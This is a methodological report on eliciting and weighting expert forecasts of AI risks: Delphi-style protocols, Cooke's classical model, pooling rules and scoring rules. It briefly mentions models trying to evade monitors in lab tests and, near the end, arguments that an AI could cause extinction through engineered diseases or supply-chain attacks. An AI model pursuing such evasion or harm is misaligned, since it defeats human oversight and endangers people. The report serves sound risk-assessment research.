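The experts then see each other's estimates and reasons, without names. One expert might have predicted 30 attacks per gang and another 3,000 because the second counted every automated scan of a network as an attack. A few minutes of discussion can resolve that, but not a disagreement about whether the police will keep up with the gangs. In that case, the analysts will at least know why the estimates differ.

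Then the experts answer again. Protocols for this stage differ mainly in how much the experts talk to each other and whether they have to agree.

| | Delphi | IDEA | Sheffield method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | Alone | Alone | Alone, with a facilitator |
| Contact | Anonymous summaries only | Discussion with a facilitator | Discussion with a facilitator, preferably in person |
| Later estimates | Alone, in one or more further rounds | Alone, once | The group agrees on one distribution |
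| Final result | The view on which the group converges, or an average after a fixed number of rounds | An average of the second estimates, with equal or unequal weights | The agreed distribution |
| Main weakness | Experts can't question each other directly | A forceful speaker can still sway people | Pressure to agree can hide uncertainty |

Researchers who use Delphi don't agree on what counts as consensus. Soares and colleagues found thresholds ranging from 51% to 80% agreement. The European Food Safety Authority's version avoids the problem by averaging the estimates after a fixed number of rounds.

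In the Sheffield method, a group that can't agree considers how a rational, impartial observer would describe its views. One team used the method to estimate how long patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, would survive after a new treatment whose trial had followed patients for only a short time. Specialists made their own estimates, looked at everyone's anonymous answers and then agreed on a joint estimate.

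Soares and colleagues suggest the Sheffield method where evidence is scarce, because the experts can learn from each other. They consider consensus less suitable for deciding what to research next, since it can understate the experts' differences. Both points apply to AI risk. IDEA looks like the best compromise for most AI questions because it lets experts argue without having to agree. For loss of control in particular, a consensus figure could hide the disagreement that readers most need to know about.

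People may also move their estimates towards the group's only because they dislike standing out. Analysts should therefore ask anyone who makes a large change to explain it. Learning of a new incident is a good reason to change an estimate, but noticing that everyone else's was lower may not be.

Finally, the analysts publish the details that reviewers need to extract, the dossier, and each expert's answers and reasons from every round, without names if necessary. Such records are often missing even in medicine. Soares and colleagues describe a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, the body that advises on which treatments England's health service should pay for. Experts had supplied 173 numbers across 23 of the submissions, but only four appraisals gave specific details of the method, such as a questionnaire or transcript.

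### How wording can change the answer

Even with a careful protocol, a badly worded question can produce unreliable estimates. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) summarises an experiment that the institute reported in 2023 on the public's estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people had to give a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they had to give odds of "1 in X", and saw the odds of events such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

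It isn't clear which format is better. People who consider extinction very unlikely may still write 1% or 5% because they rarely use smaller percentages. The lightning example may lead others to give estimates that are too low. Trained experts might be less easily swayed than the public, but analysts shouldn't assume so. Analysts could randomly assign experts to one of the two formats and report both sets of results. A simpler precaution is to show each answer in both formats before the expert confirms it, so that someone who enters 5% also sees "1 in 20".

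Small changes in wording can also shift experts' estimates. Bouchard cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for full automation differed by 69 years, depending largely on whether the question was about "tasks" or "occupations". Respondents may really expect some of that gap, since a machine that can do every task separately might not be able to do every job.

### The dispute over the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

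In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group that answers repeated surveys about the future of AI. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Their average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

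Bouchard objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, two panellists with different beliefs about AI could give the same answer:

| | Panellist A | Panellist B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 23% | 10% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | 80% | 80% |
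| Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | 10% | 20% |
| Expected share choosing "rapid" | 26% | 26% |

For panellist A, the expected share is 0.23 × 0.80 + 0.77 × 0.10, or about 26%. Someone who sees only the 26% can't work backwards to the 23%.

One of the report's authors replied in a personal capacity. The institute wants to reward accurate predictions, but nobody can objectively measure which scenario has come true, so it uses the panel's later verdict as the answer. The author argued that this relies on the wisdom of crowds and that the results could still be given as probabilities, with a note that they refer to the best-matching scenario. The question was just one of 18 in the report.

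By 2 December 2025 the institute had nevertheless corrected both the report and its online announcement. Both now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario.

The institute had a good reason to ask a question it could score, but Bouchard was right about how it reported the answer. The correction can't show what the panellists had in mind, and at least one experienced forecaster on the panel later admitted misreading the question. The institute could have avoided most of the trouble by asking panellists for their own probabilities as well as the predicted vote.

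Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario already involved a lot of progress, including AI that can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Panellists who expected less had no option to choose, and the scenarios might have anchored everyone too high. The author answered that "best matching" covered slower outcomes, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Bouchard's objection to the level of progress is weaker now, at least for software, because the best models often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a full day. Anchoring is still a concern, and the institute could test for it by giving some panellists a scenario in which AI barely improves.

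### The MIT-led Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues ran the largest recent elicitation on AI risks, published in June 2026. It had 272 experts and three monthly rounds, from September to November 2025. It covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems pursuing goals of their own, and each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. After each of the first two rounds, they saw the group's answers and anonymous reasons and could revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

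They did this for two futures. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. With business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. With pragmatic mitigations, five were still above 10%, and all 24 were at 5% or more.

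| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Environmental harm | At least 10% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Inequality and unemployment | At least 10% | 11% |

Saeri and colleagues count a harm as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something less tangible, such as a global collapse of democracy. Two experts could therefore both answer 20% for cyberattacks while one expected expensive ransomware and the other a mass killing. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equally severe. The level below catastrophic also ends at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. They had raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion after a pilot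 because some AI-related harms already exceeded that amount each year.

The percentages are also averages, so a few people can change them a lot. If nine experts answer 3% and one answers 90%, the average is 11.7%, even though nine of the ten think the catastrophe is unlikely. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. The data are published, so a reviewer can calculate the medians. The number of experts also varied widely between risks, and only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm.

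Readers also cannot combine the 18 probabilities as if the risks were independent, because the risks overlap. For example, a biological weapon designed with AI could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. The panel never estimated the actual chance of at least one catastrophe.

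"Pragmatic mitigations" is also vague. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they feared that a specific budget would anchor the experts' estimates, and they accept that the experts may have imagined different policies. The fall from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks therefore isn't an estimate of what any particular policy would achieve.

A reviewer of the cyberattack claim can use the study as evidence that many specialists take catastrophic misuse seriously. The study's 21% figure can't be used to estimate losses in 2031, because it combines cyberattacks with weapons and covers five years. For loss of control, the closest category is AI pursuing goals that conflict with human goals, where the average estimate was about 17% under business as usual and 9% with mitigation. That category includes a misaligned system that costs companies $100 billion and is then switched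 off, so the averages don't measure the chance that humanity permanently loses power.

Saeri and colleagues also note that their panellists were specialists without a record of accurate forecasts, and that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Their study had no calibration questions (questions with known answers that analysts use to score experts), so it can't show which panellists deserve more weight.

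## Scoring and weighting experts with Cooke's classical model

When experts disagree, analysts can weight them equally or try to find out who is better at this kind of estimate. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for doing the latter at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. In his classical model, analysts ask calibration questions alongside the questions of interest, score each expert on the calibration questions, and use the scores as weights. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) mentions uses in nuclear safety, in estimates of food-borne disease for the World Health Organization, and during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

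### From answers to weights

Experts give three values for every calibration and target question. The true answer should have a 5% chance of lying below the first value, a 50% chance of lying below the second and a 95% chance of lying below the third. Suppose the question is how many organisations ransomware gangs will name as victims next month, and an expert answers 300, 500 and 900. These values create four intervals: below 300, 300 to 500, 500 to 900, and above 900. If the expert's probabilities are accurate, then over many questions 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

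Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets out the scoring. Say there are N calibration questions, and s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true answers that fell in the four intervals. Analysts calculate how far these shares are from the expected ones:

T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty interval adds nothing. If the expert's probabilities are accurate and the questions are independent, T roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's statistical accuracy is the p-value of this test:

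Statistical accuracy = P(χ²₃ ≥ T)

The score is the chance that someone with accurate probabilities would do at least this badly through bad luck. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher score means that the answers fit the stated probabilities better.

With only ten questions, this test hardly penalises experts whose ranges are much too wide, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. For each question, analysts choose a background range that includes every expert's three values and the true answer, if they know it. They usually extend this range by 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the background range that an expert's four intervals take up, then for that question

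Information = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

An expert's overall information score is the average of their scores on the calibration questions. For quantities that could vary a thousandfold, such as losses from an attack, analysts can take logarithms before scoring. On a single question, an expert whose 90% range sits in the middle of the background range scores 1 if it covers about 24% of the background range and 2 if it covers about 8%. The score doesn't depend on the true answers, so anyone can get a high one by giving ranges that are too narrow.

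An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, unless the statistical accuracy is below a cut-off α:

w = statistical accuracy × information, if statistical accuracy ≥ α

w = 0, otherwise

For each target question, analysts then take the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions f:

Pooled distribution = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Analysts choose the cut-off, α, by treating the pooled distribution as another expert, scoring it on the calibration questions, and picking the α that gives the highest product of the two scores. Cooke includes a cut-off so that experts maximise their long-run expected score only by stating what they really believe. The cut-off often leaves some experts with no weight, including good ones whose answers add little to the others'. *Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) mentions that some practitioners set the cut-off low enough for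 everyone to keep some weight. Cooke considers this inconsistent with the theory but says that it has worked well.

Analysts can also weight experts separately for each question. They replace each expert's average information score with the score for that question, so an expert who gives a wide range on one question loses influence only on that question.

### An example with two experts

Two experts answer ten calibration questions for the cyberattack review. The first four rows of the table count the true answers in each interval.

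| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 5 | 2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 5 | 2 |
| Above the 95% value | 0 | 3 |
| T | 2.1 | 15.0 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.55 | 0.002 |
| Information | 1 | 2 |
| Product of the scores | 0.55 | 0.004 |
| Share of the weight | 99% | 1% |

B was 90% sure of each range, but six of the ten true answers fell outside. B's ranges were about a third as wide as A's, which doubled B's information score. This hardly matters, because B's statistical accuracy is about 300 times lower. Any cut-off above 0.002 would remove B. A wasn't perfect either, since about one true answer in ten should fall outside a 90% range. The best possible pattern with ten questions is 1, 4, 4 and 1, which scores 0.83.

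The result is sensitive to a few answers. If B's pattern had been 2, 3, 3 and 2, with four surprises instead of six, B's statistical accuracy would have been 0.10 and B would have received 27% of the weight. Ten questions can identify a badly overconfident expert, but they can't reliably separate two fairly good ones.

### Other ways to pool probabilities

The classical model takes a weighted average of experts' distributions. Analysts without calibration scores still have to choose a pooling rule, and that choice can change the answer more than most of the evidence does. For example, one expert might give a catastrophe a probability of 0.1% and another might give it 25%.

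| Rule | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 12.6% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.8% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.2% |
| Classical model, with 99% of the weight on the lower estimate | 0.3% |
| Classical model, with 99% of the weight on the higher estimate | 24.8% |

The plain average makes sense if one of the experts understands the problem and the analysts can't tell which, so that 0.1% and 25% each have a 50% chance of being the right figure. The average depends almost entirely on the higher estimate. If the first expert had said 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, it would still be 12.5%.

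For the geometric mean, analysts convert each probability to odds, multiply them and take the square root:

√(1/999 × 1/3) ≈ 0.0183, which is a probability of 1.8%

This makes sense if both experts are weighing the same evidence and their errors tend to cancel out when expressed as ratios. The rule also has an advantage when experts update on new evidence. If a new study doubles both experts' odds, the geometric mean gives 3.5% whether the experts update before the analysts pool their answers or the analysts update the pooled answer. The plain average gives 20.1% if the experts update first and 22.3% if the analysts pool first.

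Very small estimates have a huge influence on the geometric mean. If the first expert says one in a million, the pooled figure falls from 1.8% to 0.06%, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. This is a weakness because few people can tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million by introspection. The geometric mean of the public's answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's extinction experiment would largely have reflected the question's format.

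For loss of control, the plain average seems a little easier to defend, because experts disagree about whether the basic argument is sound and one side may be wrong. Analysts should still publish the two original estimates next to the average.

Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can also hide their disagreement. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions instead gives a 90% range from just above 0 to just below 11, which shows the disagreement. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) note that many people average the ends without realising that this is a separate method, equivalent to taking a harmonic mean of the experts' probability densities. In 18 of 33 studies,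 the ranges produced this way failed the test of statistical accuracy at the usual 5% level.

Averaging experts' best guesses can also give a poor estimate. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, because a few very high answers pulled it up. But the medians of the pooled distributions were close to 200, with either equal or performance weights.

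### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) summarises a 2008 comparison in which Cooke and Goossens used 45 studies to test performance weights against equal weights and against putting all the weight on the best expert. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of the 45 studies and were the best of the three options in 27. But Cooke and Goossens used the same questions to set the weights and to test them, and they measured success by the classical model's own combined score, so performance weights were almost certain to do well.

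A fairer test would compare the pooled estimates with the true answers to the target questions. These answers seldom become available, because analysts ask experts about things that nobody can measure. Colson and Cooke therefore held back some of the calibration questions. In a study with ten calibration questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight. For each choice, they set the weights using those eight questions and tested the pooled distribution on the other two. They then averaged the results over all the choices.

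They did this for 33 studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. Performance weights had the higher combined score in 26 of the 33. If there were no difference between the methods, a result at least this good would occur about one time in a thousand. Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 studies, and performance weights scored higher in 42.

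The advantage of performance weights over equal weights comes entirely from narrower ranges. On the questions held back in the 49 studies, the average statistical accuracy was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, while a perfectly accurate expert would average 0.5. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights roughly doubled the information score, which at typical values means ranges about half as wide. An insurer setting prices might accept slightly less reliable ranges in return for much narrower ones, but equal weights look like the safer choice for a regulator who wants a margin of safety against a catastrophe.

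Performance weights also don't help in every study. In a study of the effectiveness of surgical procedures, they had a higher combined score than equal weights on the questions used to set them (0.61 against 0.36), but less than half the score of equal weights on the questions held back. Colson and Cooke suggest running this check on each new study and considering equal weights if performance weights fail it.

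Cooke and colleagues also measured how close the single best estimates came to the truth. With a plain average of the experts' middle values, the typical error was 1.65 times as large as with performance weights. They call this a 65% improvement, but performance weights reduced the error by about 39%. Averaging the experts' whole distributions with equal weights achieved most of that reduction without any calibration questions, leaving an error only about 13% larger than with performance weights. Analysts who can't find calibration questions can therefore still get much of the benefit by asking experts for ranges and averaging the resulting distributions equally.

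### Are the differences between experts only noise?

Performance weights can help only if some experts are consistently better than others at this task. An expert might score badly because of tiredness or an unlucky set of questions, and do well the next time. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke devised a test of whether such chance effects explain the differences in experts' scores, and later applied it to the 49 studies.

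Researchers can test whether experts differ in skill or only by luck by scrambling their answers. For a panel of 15 experts and ten questions, a computer randomly reassigns the 15 answers to each question among 15 imaginary experts, so that each ends up with a mixture of different people's answers. The researchers score this scrambled panel and repeat the process 1,000 times. If the real experts differed only by luck, their scores should look like those of a typical scrambled panel. But if a few people are consistently good, scrambling will mix their answers with those of overconfident colleagues and lower the best scores.

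The real panel's average statistical accuracy was higher than that of 95% of the scrambled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected by chance. The researchers estimate that luck alone might explain the results in about a fifth of the panels. They also report that about three-quarters of the 530 experts would fail the statistical accuracy test at the 5% level, even though analysts had chosen them for their expertise.

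Ruling out luck as the explanation for differences in experts' performance doesn't quite rule out that equal weights are at least as good, although Cooke and colleagues conclude that it does. Some experts may be better, but ten questions may measure the difference so poorly that the weights do more harm than good. Economists who combine forecasts have often found that a simple average does as well as carefully estimated weights, which they attribute mainly to errors in the weights. The scrambling test shows that experts differ in skill, but tests on held-back questions are needed to check whether analysts can measure those differences well enough.

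### Clemen's criticism and the replies

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) first raised the problem of testing the weights on the same questions used to set them. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used the new weights to predict the answer to the missing question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily have happened by chance.

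Cooke replied with a different test. He took 13 studies with at least 16 calibration questions each, split each study's questions in half, and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons, and he put the probability of doing at least that well by chance at 0.0012. He treated the comparisons as independent, although each study supplied two of them, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that probability implies.

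Other researchers continued to get mixed results. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in an analysis of 28 studies. *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng, 2009) repeated the analysis with 40 studies and found that the difference from equal weights was no longer significant. Like Clemen, Lin and Cheng removed one question at a time.

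Colson and Cooke argue that this procedure is biased against performance weights, and they illustrate the bias with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 80% and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the pooled probability of heads is 50%. If the analysts remove one of the tails, the first expert appears to have done better on the remaining nine tosses and gets four times the weight of the second, so the pooled probability of heads rises to 68%. The analysts then use this forecast to predict the missing tail, which gets a probability of only 32%. Whichever toss they remove, the forecast gives it 32% instead of 50%. Over ten tosses, the pooled forecast's likelihood is therefore about a hundredth of what it should be (0.64^10 ≈ 0.01).

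Although the example is extreme, removing a question does take weight away from the experts who got it right. This flaw is less serious when analysts hold back several questions at once, because the same experts are less likely to have done well on all of them. Colson and Cooke's results therefore deserve more trust than Clemen's or Lin and Cheng's. Cooke helped to produce most of the favourable evidence about his own method, but the data are public, so others can check it.

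Holding back questions also makes the weights unstable. In an elicitation about ice sheets, seven experts' weights ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which 13 of the 16 questions the analysts used. Tests that hold back questions can support performance weighting as a general method, but they provide little evidence about the weights in any one study.

Clemen also asked whether the scores encourage honesty on each question. They don't, because statistical accuracy depends on the whole set of answers. Cooke defends this with an example of two weather forecasters. Each gives a 5% chance of rain on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. It rains on 5% of the first forecaster's 5% days, 15% of the 15% days, and so on. For the second forecaster, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. A common method that scores each day separately ranks the second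 forecaster higher (0.835 against 0.665), although that forecaster's probabilities are far from accurate.

Cooke takes this as an argument against scoring each question separately. But most people planning a picnic would rather listen to the second forecaster, whose probabilities are always on the correct side of 50%. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, describe a similar objection from Bolger and Rowe, who argue that the calibration questions mostly test skill with probabilities. Someone who knows little about a subject, but is aware of how little they know, could outscore a knowledgeable but overconfident expert. According to Rae and Alexander, Cooke answers that the weights are meant to reward good calibration rather than accuracy, and that there is no reason to think good calibration won't carry over to the target questions.

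An overconfident specialist's ranges on target questions will mislead people, however much the specialist knows. But the specialist may be the only person on the panel who has noticed an important mechanism, and a weight of 1% almost entirely removes that insight from the result. Good protocols already include discussion and practice with probabilities, which should reduce the problem.

### Calibration questions for cyberattacks

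According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, the ideal calibration question has an answer that nobody knows at the time but somebody will know later. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* adds that calibration questions should be closely related to the target questions. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, the targets were future changes in food prices, and the facilitator based the calibration questions on past changes.

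Analysts have found calibration questions for subjects involving hostile people as well as for physical hazards. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) lists studies of terrorism with 10 calibration questions, geopolitics with 16 and political violence with 21.

For the cyberattack claim, analysts who convene a panel in January 2027 could use questions like these:

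| Target for 2031 | Possible calibration question |
|---|---|
| Total losses | What total will the FBI's next yearly report on internet crime give for 2026? |
| What AI can do | What will be the highest score of any public model on a named hacking benchmark at the end of June 2027? |
| Number of attackers | How many ransomware gangs will name at least one new victim online in March 2027? |
| Attacks per attacker | How many victims will the average one of those gangs name that month? |
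| Success rate of attacks | What percentage of volunteers broke into the practice network in an uplift study that is not yet public? |
| Cost of a successful attack | What was the median claim for ransomware in an insurer's unpublished records for 2026? |
| Defenders' response | How many days did the median company in a security firm's unpublished data take to fix a serious flaw? |
| Losses with only 2026 AI | None |

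A panel would need at least ten questions, so the analysts should write two or more for most rows. Anyone who works for the insurer or the security firm has to skip the questions about that company's data. The questions about published figures ask what a particular source will report, because estimates of damage vary so widely that the true total could be disputed for years. This makes them easy to score, but an expert might do well on them by knowing how the FBI reports its figures rather than how criminals behave.

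Nearly all of these answers will arrive within months, while the targets are more than four years away, and accuracy over months is only weak evidence of accuracy over years. Analysts can reduce this problem a little by following the Brexit study. They could ask how much the insurer's median claim changed between 2021 and 2025, a period of similar length, because few people outside the company would know the answer. But AI tools improved so much after 2025 that the earlier period may be a poor guide to the later one.

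The last row is the most serious gap, because the whole claim depends on a comparison that nobody can score. The closest substitute is an unpublished uplift study in which one group uses a new model and the other uses an older one. Experts could estimate the difference between the groups' break-in rates, which is the effect of better AI for volunteers working on practice networks. Two or three such questions would be more relevant than any number of questions about yearly totals.

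Small panels are another constraint. Jackson and colleagues report that few people have deep knowledge of both a risk domain and AI, and their workshop participants thought that only such people could give meaningful estimates. If a panel has six members and the classical model gives almost all the weight to one, the pooled estimate is in effect that person's opinion. Analysts should publish everyone's weights and show how the pooled estimate changes without the top scorer.

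### Targets without calibration questions

For loss of control, there are no calibration questions close to the target. Analysts could ask how often the next model from a given company will try to evade a monitor in a named laboratory test, and the answer would arrive soon enough to score the experts. But accurate predictions would show an understanding of current models and tests. The major disagreements are about how systems much more capable than today's will behave and whether people could contain the damage, and skill at predicting laboratory results is hardly relevant to either. Using such scores as weights would mainly shift influence towards people whose job is testing AI models.

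Calibration questions are also a poor check on very small probabilities. When experts give 5% and 95% values, their answers can show whether the truth falls outside that range far more often than one time in ten, but not whether events they consider one-in-a-thousand are really that rare. Suppose such events actually happen one time in a hundred, ten times as often as the expert thinks. The expert would still get through ten questions about them without a surprise 90% of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). A good score on questions about ransomware therefore provides almost no support for the same expert's 0.1% estimate of a catastrophe.

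Rae and Alexander similarly conclude that expert judgment plausibly deserves special standing only for causal mechanisms that are local and well understood. A step in a ransomware attack may meet that condition, but the permanent loss of human power over AI clearly doesn't. For loss of control, analysts should weight experts equally or leave their estimates unpooled, and focus on recording their reasons.

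### AI risk studies so far

No AI risk study seems to have used performance weights. Cooke's list of applications, *SEJ applications* (2022), has headings for nuclear safety, public health, natural hazards and several other fields, but none for AI. The closest precedent on the list is its only information security entry, *Quantifying information security risks using expert judgment elicitation* (2012). *Scalable Delphi* (2026) includes Cooke's weighting among the standard elicitation methods in high-stakes fields. The AI cyber risk studies it cites include work by Murray and colleagues, who use IDEA's four-step question.

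One AI study suggests that scoring experts would be useful. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. When estimating the effect of AI on one factor, an expert gave a number three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it. Another gave the same estimate for every benchmark task, although a model that can do harder tasks should be more dangerous. With equal weights, such answers count as much as anyone else's. A few calibration questions might have shown whether these experts were careless or had reasons the others had missed.

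The researchers checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's consensus also gave wider ranges. This can identify someone who is confidently out of line, but it rewards agreement with the group, so a lone expert who is right would look bad. Calibration questions instead compare experts' answers with the true answers.

Two main obstacles that Cooke and colleagues name may explain why AI researchers haven't tried the method. Measuring performance takes time, and few analysts understand the mathematics well enough to explain it to experts and clients. Cooke and colleagues also recommend interviews or supervised meetings and advise against sending questionnaires to a large group, which rules out most current AI surveys. Still, ten calibration questions would add little to the weeks of work that a cyber risk model can already require from each expert, and analysts could publish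 the results with both equal weights and performance weights. They should decide which result is the main one before they see any answers to the target questions, so that they can't choose the weights that produce the number they prefer.

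## Judging forecasts and entering them in a review

Analysts usually give a panel calibration questions only once. People who forecast regularly build up a longer record, because some of their questions resolve every few months. Reviewers can check that record before relying on these forecasters' predictions for 2050 or 2100. The record on AI is still short and mostly covers what AI can do, with very little on harm.

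### Tournaments, panels and markets

In a forecasting tournament, participants answer questions that organisers write, revise their probabilities over weeks or months, and win prizes if they are the most accurate. An expert panel is a standing group that answers repeated surveys. The dispute over predicted vote shares arose in one such panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, who answer monthly surveys alongside superforecasters and members of the public. For many quantities, each person gives a low, a middle and a high estimate. They put a 25% chance on the true value being below the low estimate and a 25% chance on it being above the high one.

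In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens. A trader who thinks the event has a 40% chance expects to profit by buying a contract at 30 cents. Such purchases push the price up, so people read the price as a probability. This reading is unreliable for human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect, and for distant events in general. Someone who can earn 4% a year elsewhere would pay only about 5 cents today for a dollar that is certain to arrive at the end of 2100, so a low price for a contract on a catastrophe by 2100 wouldn't mean that traders thought it unlikely.

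### Resolution

Nobody can check a forecast until its question resolves, that is, until someone compares what happened with criteria fixed in advance. Question writers have to specify the source of the answer, the threshold, the deadline and a procedure for unclear cases.

Even then, an event can fall just outside the criteria. In Wave 9 of the panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, one question was when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. A reviewer who had recorded the question as "Will a government restrict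 an AI model?" would have counted the suspension as a yes.

### Proper scoring rules

Once questions have resolved, organisers can score the forecasts. A common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event 80% scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who gives it 50% scores 0.25 either way.

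A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that a ransomware gang has a 70% chance of naming a new victim this week. The next table shows the forecaster's expected score for three answers, under the Brier score and under a simpler rule, the absolute difference between p and o.

| Answer | Expected Brier score | Expected plain distance |
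|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the plain distance, the forecaster does best by exaggerating to 100%. The Brier score removes this incentive, because for a belief q and an answer r the expected score is

(r − q)² + q(1 − q)

and the first term is zero only when r equals q.

Like calibration questions, the Brier score is a weak test of very small probabilities. If a disaster has a 1% chance, a forecaster who says 0.1% scores only 0.00008 worse on average than one who says 1%. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever happened. It is also proper, and it separates the two forecasters more clearly if the disaster occurs, because the first scores −6.9 and the second −4.6.

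### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast nuclear, biological, climate and AI risks. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, describes four stages in which participants worked in teams to refine their forecasts and reasons. They could win prizes for good written reasons as well as for accuracy.

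The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others' answers best scored highest. The table shows the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. A catastrophe means more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left.

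| AI risk | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' figure for catastrophe by 2100 is almost six times as high, and their figure for extinction by then is eight times as high. Participants with low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Those with high estimates answered that an AI system would have many possible methods, from engineered diseases to attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once.

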